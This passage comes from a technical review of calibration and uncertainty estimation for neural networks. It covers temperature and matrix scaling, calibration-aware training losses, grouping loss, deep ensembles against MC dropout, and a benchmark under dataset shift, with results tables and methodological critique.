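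The same caution applies to the best result for structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues' name for their penalised matrix. Unlike Kull's version, it applies a temperature first, so that one set of penalties suits models with both high and low confidence. On the 1,365 tabular problems, a well-implemented temperature lowered the NLL by 0.0148 on average, and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.0210. In rankings across the 65 underlying datasets, structured matrix scaling was the only method that beat every other by a statistically significant margin. But only two of the seven kinds of classifier were neural networks, and the rest were logistic regression and four methods based on decision trees, so the average reveals little about neural networks in particular. Dirichlet calibration lowered the NLL by only 0.0089, but it ran with a fixed default penalty because the recommended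 search would have taken too long.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Berta and colleagues fitted only the vector version of their method. It lowered NLL by 0.002 compared with a single temperature on each of two networks. Vector scaling without penalties did worse than the temperature on both networks, and left one worse than with no correction. Mattei and Loureiro conclude from this line of work that carefully penalised matrix scaling can be competitive with temperature scaling. That is slightly too cautious, since penalised matrix scaling usually beats temperature scaling, but the gains on modern image networks would rarely matter to a user.

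### A temperature for each input

The corrections so far use only the network's outputs. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, also use the network's features, the internal values from which it computes the logits. They object that a single temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including correct ones that are already underconfident.

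Their method gives each image its own temperature. A small additional network learns to represent each class as a cluster of features. It measures how well a new image fits each cluster, and a second small network turns these measurements into a temperature. Images far from the centre of their cluster are more often wrong, so they should get a higher temperature. Both parts learn from held-out images, in under a minute for most of the datasets. As with a single temperature, the predicted class never changes. (This does not contradict the uniqueness proof of Mattei and Loureiro, which covers only linear corrections.)

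Joy and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They report a lower ECE than with a single temperature. However, ECE is a poor test of this method because it would miss any gain in discrimination. Such a gain is possible because the features may indicate which of two equally confident predictions is more likely to be wrong.

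### Losses that train for calibration

Training can change the features, so a better loss could in principle improve calibration more than any correction applied afterwards. For a fair comparison, both the specially trained network and the plain one should have a fitted temperature, since fitting it takes almost no compute.

In 2018, Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues, in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, proposed a loss that penalises miscalibration directly. ECE itself is unsuitable for training because it jumps whenever a prediction crosses the edge of a bin. Their penalty compares pairs of predictions instead. For a batch of m examples, let r be the confidence of a prediction and c be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The square of the penalty is

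(1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j), with k(r_i, r_j) = exp(−|r_i − r_j| / 0.4)

The function k, called a kernel, gives more weight to pairs of predictions with similar confidence. The penalty is large if such predictions are mostly overconfident, because their products are then mostly positive, and close to zero if their errors balance out. Training minimises the usual NLL plus a multiple of the penalty, and takes at most 10% longer. In practice, the researchers reweighted the examples so that correct and incorrect predictions counted equally, because a network makes few mistakes on its training data.

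Across the ten networks tested both with and without a temperature, the kernel loss lowered the ECE by a median of 3.3 percentage points before temperature scaling. Once the kernel-loss and plain networks both had a fitted temperature, the median advantage shrank to about 0.15 points, and the plain network did better in three of the ten cases. The table shows the five networks for which the paper also reports the number of very confident predictions.

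| Dataset and network | ECE before temperature: plain, kernel | ECE after temperature: plain, kernel | Predictions above 99% confidence after temperature: plain, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6%, 1.1% | 1.21%, 1.19% | 40%, 68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3%, 1.2% | 0.9%, 1.1% | 51%, 66% |
| Birds, Inception-v3 | 2.6%, 2.3% | 2.0%, 1.4% | 40%, 41% |
| IMDB film reviews | 4.9%, 0.4% | 1.0%, 0.2% | 12%, 19% |
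| 20 News | 16.5%, 6.5% | 15.8%, 6.2% | 0%, 42% |

The large remaining gap on 20 News is suspect. The temperature made the overconfident plain network underconfident, so some lower temperature would probably have given a much better ECE.

The last column is stronger evidence for the kernel loss. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-110 trained with it made 68% of its predictions with more than 99% confidence, and 99.8% of those were correct. The plain network was that confident in 40% of its predictions, with 99.6% correct. A hospital that automatically accepted diagnoses above 99% confidence would have far fewer cases to check by hand if it used the kernel-trained network. Some of this advantage may come from better discrimination, and some may only reflect the choice of threshold, since the hospital could accept more of the plain network's cases by lowering it.

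Focal loss takes a simpler approach and weakens the reward for confidence. If p is the probability given to the true label, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0, the focal loss is the ordinary NLL. With γ = 2, an example whose true label has a probability of 0.9 contributes only a hundredth of its usual loss, so training does little to push that probability to 0.99. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) explains the effect through a lower bound on the focal loss that subtracts γ times the entropy of the prediction, so minimising the loss favours more spread-out predictions.

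Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability of one of two classes is 80%, the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the network reports about 63%. This underconfidence can offset the overconfidence that a network acquires late in training, but the two are not guaranteed to match, which is a good reason to fit a temperature afterwards. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) reports that focal loss alone produces very well calibrated networks, but it claims the best calibration for focal loss combined with temperature scaling, so the method is more a supplement to the baseline than a replacement for it.

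Label smoothing changes the training labels instead of the loss. The true class might get a target of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other classes. A network that fits these targets exactly will be underconfident on images it always classifies correctly, which a temperature below 1 can partly undo. Platt used a form of softened labels in 1999, when he fitted his correction on the training data. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues tested a related method that rewards high entropy directly, but they did not test label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the related method reduced the ResNet-110's ECE from 4.6% to 2.1%, but only 7% of the predictions still had a confidence above 99%, and only 97% of those were correct.

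*Rethinking early stopping: Refine, then calibrate*, another 2025 paper by Berta and his co-authors, argues that training need not aim for calibration if a temperature will correct it afterward. Developers usually stop training when the validation loss is lowest, but that loss combines calibration error with refinement error, which no adjustment of the outputs can remove. The paper proposes fitting a correction repeatedly during training, using it to estimate the refinement error, and stopping when that estimate is lowest. This method would suit the ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which kept getting more accurate while its NLL got worse.

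### Four auxiliary losses that made no difference

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) examined whether a calibrated classifier needs extra training losses. The method passes features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet through a small trainable network, compares the result with a learned prototype for each class, and applies a single temperature fitted on validation data. The original design also had four auxiliary losses, including one that pushed the prototypes apart and one that widened the gap between the top two classes.

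On CIFAR-10, Ray and Srivastava removed these losses one at a time and trained each version three times. The complete version had an ECE of 0.0244, and the four reduced versions had ECEs between 0.0225 and 0.0238. No removal made a statistically significant difference on any measure. Three runs are too few to rule out a small effect, but the results show no benefit that would justify the extra complexity.

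VOLTA's comparison with other methods is much less convincing. Its reported ECE on CIFAR-10 is 0.0100, against 0.0268 for temperature scaling. But its features come from a network trained on 1.28 million photographs, while the baseline is a small network trained from scratch on 40,000 images. Both have a fitted temperature, so the difference comes more from the networks than from the calibration method.

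The training was also unequal between VOLTA and the ten baselines. The baselines shared one fixed set of training settings, with minor exceptions. VOLTA had its own optimiser and schedule, and its training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, compared with 10 for the baselines. The paper describes no tuning of either VOLTA or the baselines. The size of VOLTA's lead is also uncertain, because the ECE of 0.0244 in the removal experiments is close to the baseline's 0.0268. The abstract lists ensemble methods among the baselines, but the results include no deep ensemble.

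### Errors that cancel between groups

A network can have an ECE of zero and still make confidence errors that no single temperature could fix. Suppose a network chooses between two diagnoses for each of 200 scans, 100 from an old scanner and 100 from a new one, always with 80% confidence.

| Scanner | Scans | Confidence | Correct | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 80% | 70 | 10 points too high |
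| New | 100 | 80% | 90 | 10 points too low |
| Both | 200 | 80% | 160 | none |

The network's 80% accuracy matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. Fitting a temperature on these scans gives T = 1, which changes nothing. A higher temperature would help the old scanner's patients but harm the new scanner's patients more. If the clinic sends every scan with a confidence below 75% to a doctor, it sends none and accepts 40 wrong diagnoses. With the correct confidences of 70% for the old scanner and 90% for the new one, it would send all the old scanner's scans and accept only 10 wrong diagnoses.

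Statisticians call the resulting loss grouping loss. Let Y be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if not, f its confidence, and η the true chance that it is correct given the input. Let c be the average of η over all inputs with the same confidence. The expected squared error then has three parts:

E(Y − f)² = E(Y − η)² + E(c − f)² + E(η − c)²

These are the noise in the outcomes (0.15 for the scans), the calibration error (0) and the grouping loss (0.01). In the decomposition of proper scores, grouping loss appears as missing discrimination. Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling cannot remove it, because they make the same adjustment for any two inputs with the same model outputs. The kernel penalty is also zero for the scans, because it compares predictions only by confidence. An input-dependent temperature could help if the features can be used to tell which scanner took the image.

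Such groups can arise without any difference in equipment. Suppose two breeds of dog look identical in half of all photographs and clearly different in the rest. A network that has memorised its training labels may be equally confident in both halves, but only 50% accurate in the first and 100% accurate in the second. The best single temperature then gives 75% confidence for every photograph, which is 25 points too high in the first half and 25 points too low in the second. A single temperature can achieve less the more the overlap between classes varies from region to region.

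A developer who knows the groups can check each one separately, but often nobody knows them in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, try to find them from the data. Their method learns a map that places inputs with similar calibration errors close together. It estimates the error at any point by averaging Y − f over the examples around it, giving nearer ones more weight. The training objective favours maps on which these averages are large, because overconfident and underconfident examples then no longer cancel out. A penalty prevents the method from isolating single examples and mistaking noise for a pattern.

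The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial examples in three clusters. The true log-odds were one unit below the model's in the first cluster, equal to them in the second and one unit above them in the third. When the model's confidence was 50%, the true probabilities were therefore about 27%, 50% and 73%. The overall reliability diagram still looked nearly perfect. The method was not given the cluster labels, but its error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

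Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied it to the answers of twelve language models on four benchmarks. Opposing errors were common, but some models erred in much the same direction everywhere. Where the errors differed most between regions, correcting each region separately reduced calibration error that temperature scaling and isotonic regression had left. Correcting by region needs many more labels than fitting one temperature, because the estimate for a region is unreliable when few labelled examples lie nearby.

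## Deep ensembles against approximate Bayesian networks

A correction fitted on top of one network can use only what that network computes, so it cannot distinguish images from an old scanner and a new one if the network produces the same features for both. A second network trained from a different random start may treat the two kinds of image differently, and a deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained this way.

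*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to approximate Bayesian networks and tested them mainly against MC dropout. It called the method non-Bayesian, a label that *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* later disputed.

Averaging several networks was already an old idea. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, used it to reduce classification errors, and Perrone and Cooper (1992), in *When Networks Disagree*, combined ten networks started from different random weights. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called such groups committees and measured how much their members disagreed. Heskes (1996), in *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, turned the variation among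 networks into confidence intervals. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore went too far in suggesting that nobody had studied ensembles for uncertainty before. The new part of their paper was the comparison with Bayesian approximations. Two of the three reviewers whose reports NIPS (2017) published remarked that the method itself was not very new.

### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps, one of them optional:

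1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and use a proper scoring rule as its loss. The usual NLL is one, so an ordinary classifier needs no change.
2. Give each of M copies of the network its own random initial weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five copies.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
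4. Optionally, add adversarial examples during training. These are training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
5. For a new input x, average the members' probabilities: p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y | x).

The members never interact during training, so a developer with five machines can train all five at once.

The adversarial example for an input x with loss ℓ is x + ε × sign(∇ₓℓ). Every input value moves up or down by ε, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set to 1% of that value's range in the training data. The network trains on both the original and the shifted input with the same label, which should make its predictions smoother around the training points. In their experiments, this adversarial training helped on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On SVHN, which contains house numbers, it helped a single network slightly and larger ensembles less. It made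 no significant difference in regression. One of the NIPS reviewers considered adversarial training the weakest part of the paper and doubted that smoothness leads to calibration. Later researchers have usually left it out. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), for example, describes a deep ensemble as the same network retrained many times with different initialisations.

The method also covers regression, in which a network predicts a number such as a house price. A regression network usually outputs a single value and trains on squared error. Here each member m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for every input, and training minimises the NLL of a bell curve with that mean and variance:

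½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

To combine the members, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a single bell curve with the mean and variance of the mixture:

μ\* = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ_m (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ\*²

The second formula equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The average variance reflects the noise the members estimate in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and the variance of the means reflects their disagreement (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose two members predict prices of $200,000 and $240,000 for a house, each with a standard deviation of $10,000. The ensemble predicts $220,000. In units of $1,000, its variance is 100 + 400 = 500, so its standard deviation is about $22,000. The true average of the two members' bell curves has two peaks with a dip at $220,000. A reviewer asked what justified replacing it with a single bell curve.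 The reason given in the paper is convenience, because the quantiles of a single bell curve are easy to compute.

### Why every member sees all the data

Random forests, which average many decision trees, train each tree on a different random sample of the data. This is called bagging. From a training set of N examples, it draws N at random for each member and puts each one back before the next draw. The chance that a given example appears at least once in the sample is

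1 − (1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

Each member therefore never sees about 37% of the training examples.

In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) measured how much bagging reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a single network had an accuracy of 77.06%. An ensemble of four networks with different random starts reached 80.72%, while an ensemble of four bagged networks reached 78.40%. In one of their two ImageNet experiments, an ensemble of five bagged networks scored 55.02%, worse than the 58.90% of a single network trained on all the data. Bagging also puts duplicates in each sample, so Lee and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 ensemble on 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the total, with no duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the missing images were the main cause. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that bagging made their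 ensembles worse, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) found the same in every experiment it reports.

Missing data only partly explains why bagging does not improve deep ensembles. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the number of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bagging over simpler ensembles. Presumably the random starting weights already make the members differ enough. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks with different starting weights tend to learn quite different functions, whereas variational approximations tend to stay near one solution. Bagging is more useful for models that would otherwise come out the same every time they are trained.

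Training all the members on the same data can make a deep ensemble overconfident when data are scarce, because the members all learn from the same noisy labels. If several houses in a small training set happened to sell for too much, every member learns the inflated price, and their agreement makes it look certain. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured this effect by simulating fresh labels for a dataset of protein structures. With fewer than 5,000 examples, label noise accounted for most of the variation between networks, and an ordinary deep ensemble does not capture this source of variation. The threshold will differ for other data, but five of the ten regression datasets in the original ensemble paper have fewer than 2,000 examples.

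### What averaging guarantees

Suppose one member gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. Their individual penalties under the NLL are 0.11 and 1.20, an average of 0.65. The ensemble gives the label a probability of 0.6, and its penalty is 0.51. Averaging helps because the negative logarithm is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. For any number of members,

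−log[(1/M) Σ_m p_m] ≤ (1/M) Σ_m (−log p_m)

This holds for every example, so on any test set an ensemble's NLL is at most the average NLL of its members. The same is true of the Brier score, which is also convex. The ensemble may still be worse than its best member. In the example, the first member alone would have scored 0.11, but nobody knows which member to trust before seeing the label.

More members also help, on average. Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that adding a member never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable, as they are when the same procedure produces them all. For example, an ensemble of five is the average of the five ensembles of four formed by leaving out one member at a time. By convexity, its loss is no higher than their average loss. The five smaller ensembles all have the same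 expected loss because their members are interchangeable, so the expected loss with five members is no higher than with four.

An ensemble's accuracy, unlike its NLL, can be worse than that of its average member. Suppose the three members of a two-class ensemble give the true label probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong. Its NLL is still 0.92, lower than the members' average of 1.17. When Mattei and Garreau used a network to tell melanomas from benign growths in photographs of skin lesions, the NLL fell steadily as they averaged more predictions, but the accuracy showed no clear trend.

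The expected squared error of an average of M independent members is a fixed part plus a variable part divided by M. Two members remove half of the variable part, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%, which is a reasonable argument for stopping at five. The fixed part is the error all members share, so averaging does not reduce it.

One reviewer objected that deep ensembles, unlike Bayesian methods, come without a mathematical framework or guarantees. The averaging inequality is a weak guarantee because it only compares an ensemble with its own members. If all five members give a wrong label a probability of 99%, so does the ensemble. The inequality also gives no reason to prefer deep ensembles to MC dropout, which averages predictions too; Mattei and Garreau used dropout for their skin-lesion test. Only experiments can show which method's averaged predictions differ in more useful ways.

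### Ten regression datasets

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a standard test for approximate Bayesian networks, in which small networks predict quantities such as house prices and concrete strength. Each network had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets, and trained for 40 epochs. The ensembles had five members. Most results are averages over 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets. The dropout results come from Gal and Ghahramani's paper.

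The root-mean-square error (RMSE) in the table measures only how far the predicted means are from the true values. The NLL also depends on the predicted variances and can be negative in regression. Lower values are better for both.

| Dataset | Examples | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | **2.97** | 3.28 | 2.46 | **2.41** |
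| Concrete | 1,030 | **5.23** | 6.03 | **3.04** | 3.06 |
| Energy | 768 | **1.66** | 2.09 | 1.99 | **1.38** |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.10 | **0.09** | −0.95 | **−1.20** |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 0.01 | **0.00** | −3.80 | **−5.63** |
| Power plant | 9,568 | **4.02** | 4.11 | 2.80 | **2.79** |
| Protein | 45,730 | **4.36** | 4.71 | 2.89 | **2.83** |
| Wine | 1,599 | **0.62** | 0.64 | **0.93** | 0.94 |
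| Yacht | 308 | **1.11** | 1.58 | 1.55 | **1.18** |
| Year prediction | 515,345 | **8.85** | 8.89 | 3.59 | **3.35** |

The ensembles had the better NLL on eight of the ten datasets and the worse RMSE on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the RMSE as slightly worse on some datasets, which is generous to their method, since it was 26% higher on Energy and 42% higher on Yacht. (Some smaller differences are hard to judge, partly because the paper reprints error margins for dropout that Gal and Ghahramani had found to be 4.5 times too large.)

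They attribute the worse RMSE to training the members on NLL instead of squared error. The NLL divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a network can lower its loss on a difficult example by predicting a larger variance instead of a better mean. The appendix supports this only in part. Five networks trained on squared error had an RMSE of 1.61 on Energy, slightly better than dropout, but their RMSE on Yacht was 2.78, much worse than the ordinary ensemble's.

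The appendix also shows that a single network achieves much of the improvement in NLL without averaging. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks use one noise level for a whole dataset, while a network that outputs its own variance can vary the noise level by input. On Energy, one such network had an NLL of 1.61, so the learned variance may account for 0.38 of the 0.61 by which the ensemble beat dropout. On Naval propulsion, averaging didn't improve the NLL, which was −5.65 for one network and −5.63 for the ensemble.

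Ensembles worked badly when their networks did not learn a variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error and used only their disagreement as the variance. The NLL on Energy was 9.54, and on the year-prediction data, the 80% prediction intervals contained only 20% of the true values. In these regression tests, using a proper scoring rule as the loss mattered more than the number of networks.

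### Images and unseen classes

In classification, the training loss gives ensembles no advantage over dropout, because dropout classifiers also train on the NLL. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on MNIST and SVHN and compared ensembles of M networks with M dropout samples. The ensembles had lower error, NLL and Brier scores, and the result was similar with two other network designs on MNIST.

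A reviewer pointed out that matching M in this way is unfair, because another dropout sample needs only one more pass through the trained network, whereas another ensemble member needs a full training run. Five members take about as long to make a prediction as five dropout samples, but they need five times the training and memory. The same reviewer noted that, according to the published curves, ensembles did better even when dropout used more samples, so drawing more samples from a single trained network would not have closed the gap. Whether the improvement justifies the extra resources is a separate question, for which the natural comparison would be a larger single network using the same resources.

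Lakshminarayanan and colleagues lacked the computing power to run a dropout comparison on ImageNet, so their experiment there shows only how an ensemble of Inception networks, a standard image-recognition design at the time, improves with more networks.

| Members | Top-1 error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

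Five members achieved 88% of the improvement that ten did, in both error and NLL. The NLL closely follows a constant plus a term proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of members. Fitted to the first and last rows, this formula predicts an NLL of 0.865 for two members and 0.808 for five, with a limit of about 0.77 as members are added. The single network had no fitted temperature, and fitting one might have lowered its NLL but could not have reduced its error.

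The last group of tests used inputs from classes that the networks had never seen. Networks trained on MNIST digits received images of letters, and networks trained on SVHN received CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the entropy of the predictions, which should be high on such inputs. Tests on corrupted images of known classes came only with the 2019 benchmark.

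Disagreement among members raises an ensemble's entropy even if every member is certain. Five networks that are each certain of a different digit have zero entropy individually, but their average gives each of those digits a probability of 20% and has an entropy of 1.61. On the letters, adding members to the ensembles raised entropy much faster than adding samples to dropout. For some letters, dropout continued to put almost all the probability on one digit. This fits the finding by Fort and colleagues, since dropout samples all come from the same trained network and are likely to repeat its mistakes.

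To test the methods in practical use, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed digits and letters and kept only predictions above a chosen confidence. Any letter that passed the threshold counted as an error. Dropout's accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensembles did much better. But the ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Differently initialised networks can all make the same mistake when a new kind of input closely resembles a familiar one, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error.

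### Dropout with longer training

The main reply concerned the regression tests. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) noticed that researchers had run the standard test in two ways. Some trained for a short, fixed time, as in the original dropout experiments, and others trained until their networks stopped improving. One group had compared fully trained networks using its new Bayesian method with the old dropout results from short training. Others had compared their methods only with that new method or with other baselines from short training, and not with dropout.

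Mukhoti and colleagues trained dropout networks for 4,000 epochs. In one version, they also searched for the best dropout rate and noise level, using a fifth of the training data as a validation set. With equal training, dropout matched or beat most of the newer methods.

They did not test deep ensembles, but they used nine of the same ten datasets, so one can set their NLL results beside those of the ensemble paper:

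| Dataset | Original dropout | Tuned dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | **2.40** | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | **2.93** | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.99 | **1.21** | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | −0.95 | −1.14 | **−1.20** |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −4.45 | **−5.63** |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.80 | **2.79** |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.87 | **2.83** |
| Wine | **0.93** | **0.93** | 0.94 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.25 | **1.18** |

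The ensembles beat the original dropout results on seven of these nine datasets. They beat tuned dropout on five, and three of the nine differences from tuned dropout are only 0.01. Energy was one of the ensembles' clearest wins over the original dropout results, but tuned dropout clearly beats them there. Their largest remaining lead is on Naval propulsion, where a single network with a learned variance did as well as an ensemble of five.

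This comparison is unfair to the ensembles, however. Their members trained for 40 epochs each, or 200 in total, against 4,000 for the dropout networks, and had no comparable tuning. On Energy, tuned dropout had an RMSE of 0.54 and the ensemble 2.09, although both used a single hidden layer of 50 units. This gap suggests that the ensemble members were far from fully trained, and longer training might have improved their NLL as well. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) used the fully trained dropout results "for a more fair comparison" but copied the ensemble results from the original paper, so the ensembles still had only the shorter training.

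The regression test is also sensitive to choices that have little to do with uncertainty. When Gal and Ghahramani added a second hidden layer to their dropout network and trained it for longer, its NLL on Protein fell from 2.89 to 2.70, below the ensemble's 2.83. Differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little, because changes to depth and training time can move the result by more than that.

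Mukhoti and colleagues ran no image experiments, so their reply did not overturn the ensembles' lead in classification and on unseen classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained the dropout classifiers for those tests themselves instead of relying on older results. On MNIST, though, they report trying only two dropout rates, 0.1 and 0.5, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap there too.

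## The 2019 benchmark under dataset shift

Ovadia and colleagues reduced the problem of unequal tuning by training all the main methods themselves. They used the same automatic search to choose settings for every method, except on ImageNet, where they did no such search. They mainly asked whether a method's probabilities stay calibrated when the data drift away from the training data. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who co-wrote the benchmark paper, also co-invented deep ensembles and so had a stake in the result. The group published its code and its networks' predictions, so others could check the figures.

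### Methods and data

The benchmark compared a plain network, the same network with a fitted temperature, MC dropout, variational inference and a deep ensemble of ten members. It also included versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they randomise only the last layer. It did not include a sampling method such as HMC, so it does not show how well a closer approximation to the posterior would have performed.

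| Training data | Network | Shifted data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at five strengths | House numbers (SVHN) |
| ImageNet photographs | 50-layer ResNet | 16 corruptions at five strengths | None |
| Ten of the 20 News topics | LSTM, which reads text word by word | The other ten topics | Sentences from another collection |
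| Criteo advertising records | Three hidden layers | Records with randomly replaced entries | None |

The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, and weather effects such as fog and snow. Each is applied at five strengths, which gives 80 corrupted copies of a test set. None of these copies were used for training or tuning. Hyperparameter search and temperature fitting both used unshifted validation data, as they would have to in practice, when a developer doesn't yet know how the data will change.

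On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues applied variational inference to only one layer in each ResNet block and removed batch normalisation, so the network differed from those used for the other methods. They could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet.

### Corrupted images

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became stronger. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, a 2020 paper on a rival method, recalculated the results from the published predictions. It reports that the plain network's ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.6% on clean images to 9.8%, 13.9%, 18.3%, 23.6% and 31.5% at the five increasing corruption strengths.

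The table below compares the main methods by ECE, in percent. The quartiles come from Ovadia and colleagues and cover the corrupted test sets at all strengths. The last column comes from the recalculation and gives the average ECE over the 16 corruptions at the highest strength.

| Dataset and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean at highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
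| CIFAR-10, temperature | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | **2.1** | **3.4** | 17.4 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | **11.0** | **16.1** |
| ImageNet, plain | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet, temperature | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| ImageNet, dropout | **1.7** | 4.3 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2 | **3.2** | **5.3** | **8.8** |

The ensemble's advantage in ECE comes from the harder cases. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a better lower quartile than the ensemble, and dropout had a slightly better median. At the highest corruption strength, temperature scaling removed 37% of the plain network's ECE on CIFAR-10 and 18% on ImageNet, while the ensemble removed 49% and 55%. Even with this reduction, temperature scaling's ECE was many times higher than under mild corruption. The ensemble was also poorly calibrated in some cases, with an ECE above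 25% for a quarter of the corruptions at the highest strength on CIFAR-10.

The next table gives the Brier scores of the same methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, highest strength | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.425 | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.964 |
| Temperature | 0.392 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.945 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble | **0.299** | **0.639** | **0.667** | **0.888** |

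On ImageNet, temperature scaling improved the median Brier score by 0.007 and the ensemble by 0.066. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy under shift, so much of its lead comes from better classification, which temperature scaling cannot provide.

These figures do not support Ovadia and colleagues' statement that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. At the highest strength on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had the better average ECE and Brier score. On ImageNet, despite its lower ECE, dropout had a worse median Brier score and NLL (3.05 against 2.91) than even the plain network. The lack of tuning on ImageNet may partly explain this.

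The rival method in the 2020 paper is a form of variational inference with an extra loss that rewards certainty about correct predictions and uncertainty about wrong ones. At the highest corruption strength, its average ECE was 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.4% on ImageNet, both lower than the ensemble's. The ensemble had slightly better Brier scores, at 0.639 against 0.646 on CIFAR-10 and 0.888 against 0.900 on ImageNet. So a well-designed Bayesian approximation can be better calibrated than an ensemble under these corruptions, though this one did not give better predictions overall.

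### Five members, or one wider network

Ovadia and colleagues used an ensemble of ten members, but fewer would have been enough. When they varied its size on blurred CIFAR-10 images, five members gave most of the benefit, although the Brier score kept improving up to 50.

A ten-member ensemble also has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might have explained its lead. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. This is good evidence that a moderate increase in width does not reproduce the ensemble's gain. However, the wider networks were still smaller than the ensemble, because doubling the filters multiplies the weights in most layers by only about four.

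Once trained, the ensemble needed less compute than dropout to make predictions. On CIFAR-10, it made ten forward passes for each prediction, compared with 128 for the dropout network.

Later studies mostly support the ensembles' lead under shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of medical scanner or geographic location. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction was used. These ensembles were random groups of three networks that could differ in design, so they were not strictly deep ensembles. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) is less favourable. It compared ECE on three pairs of unshifted and shifted test sets. Ensembles held up somewhat better on one pair, but their results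 largely overlapped with those of single networks on the other two.

### Digits, text and advertisements

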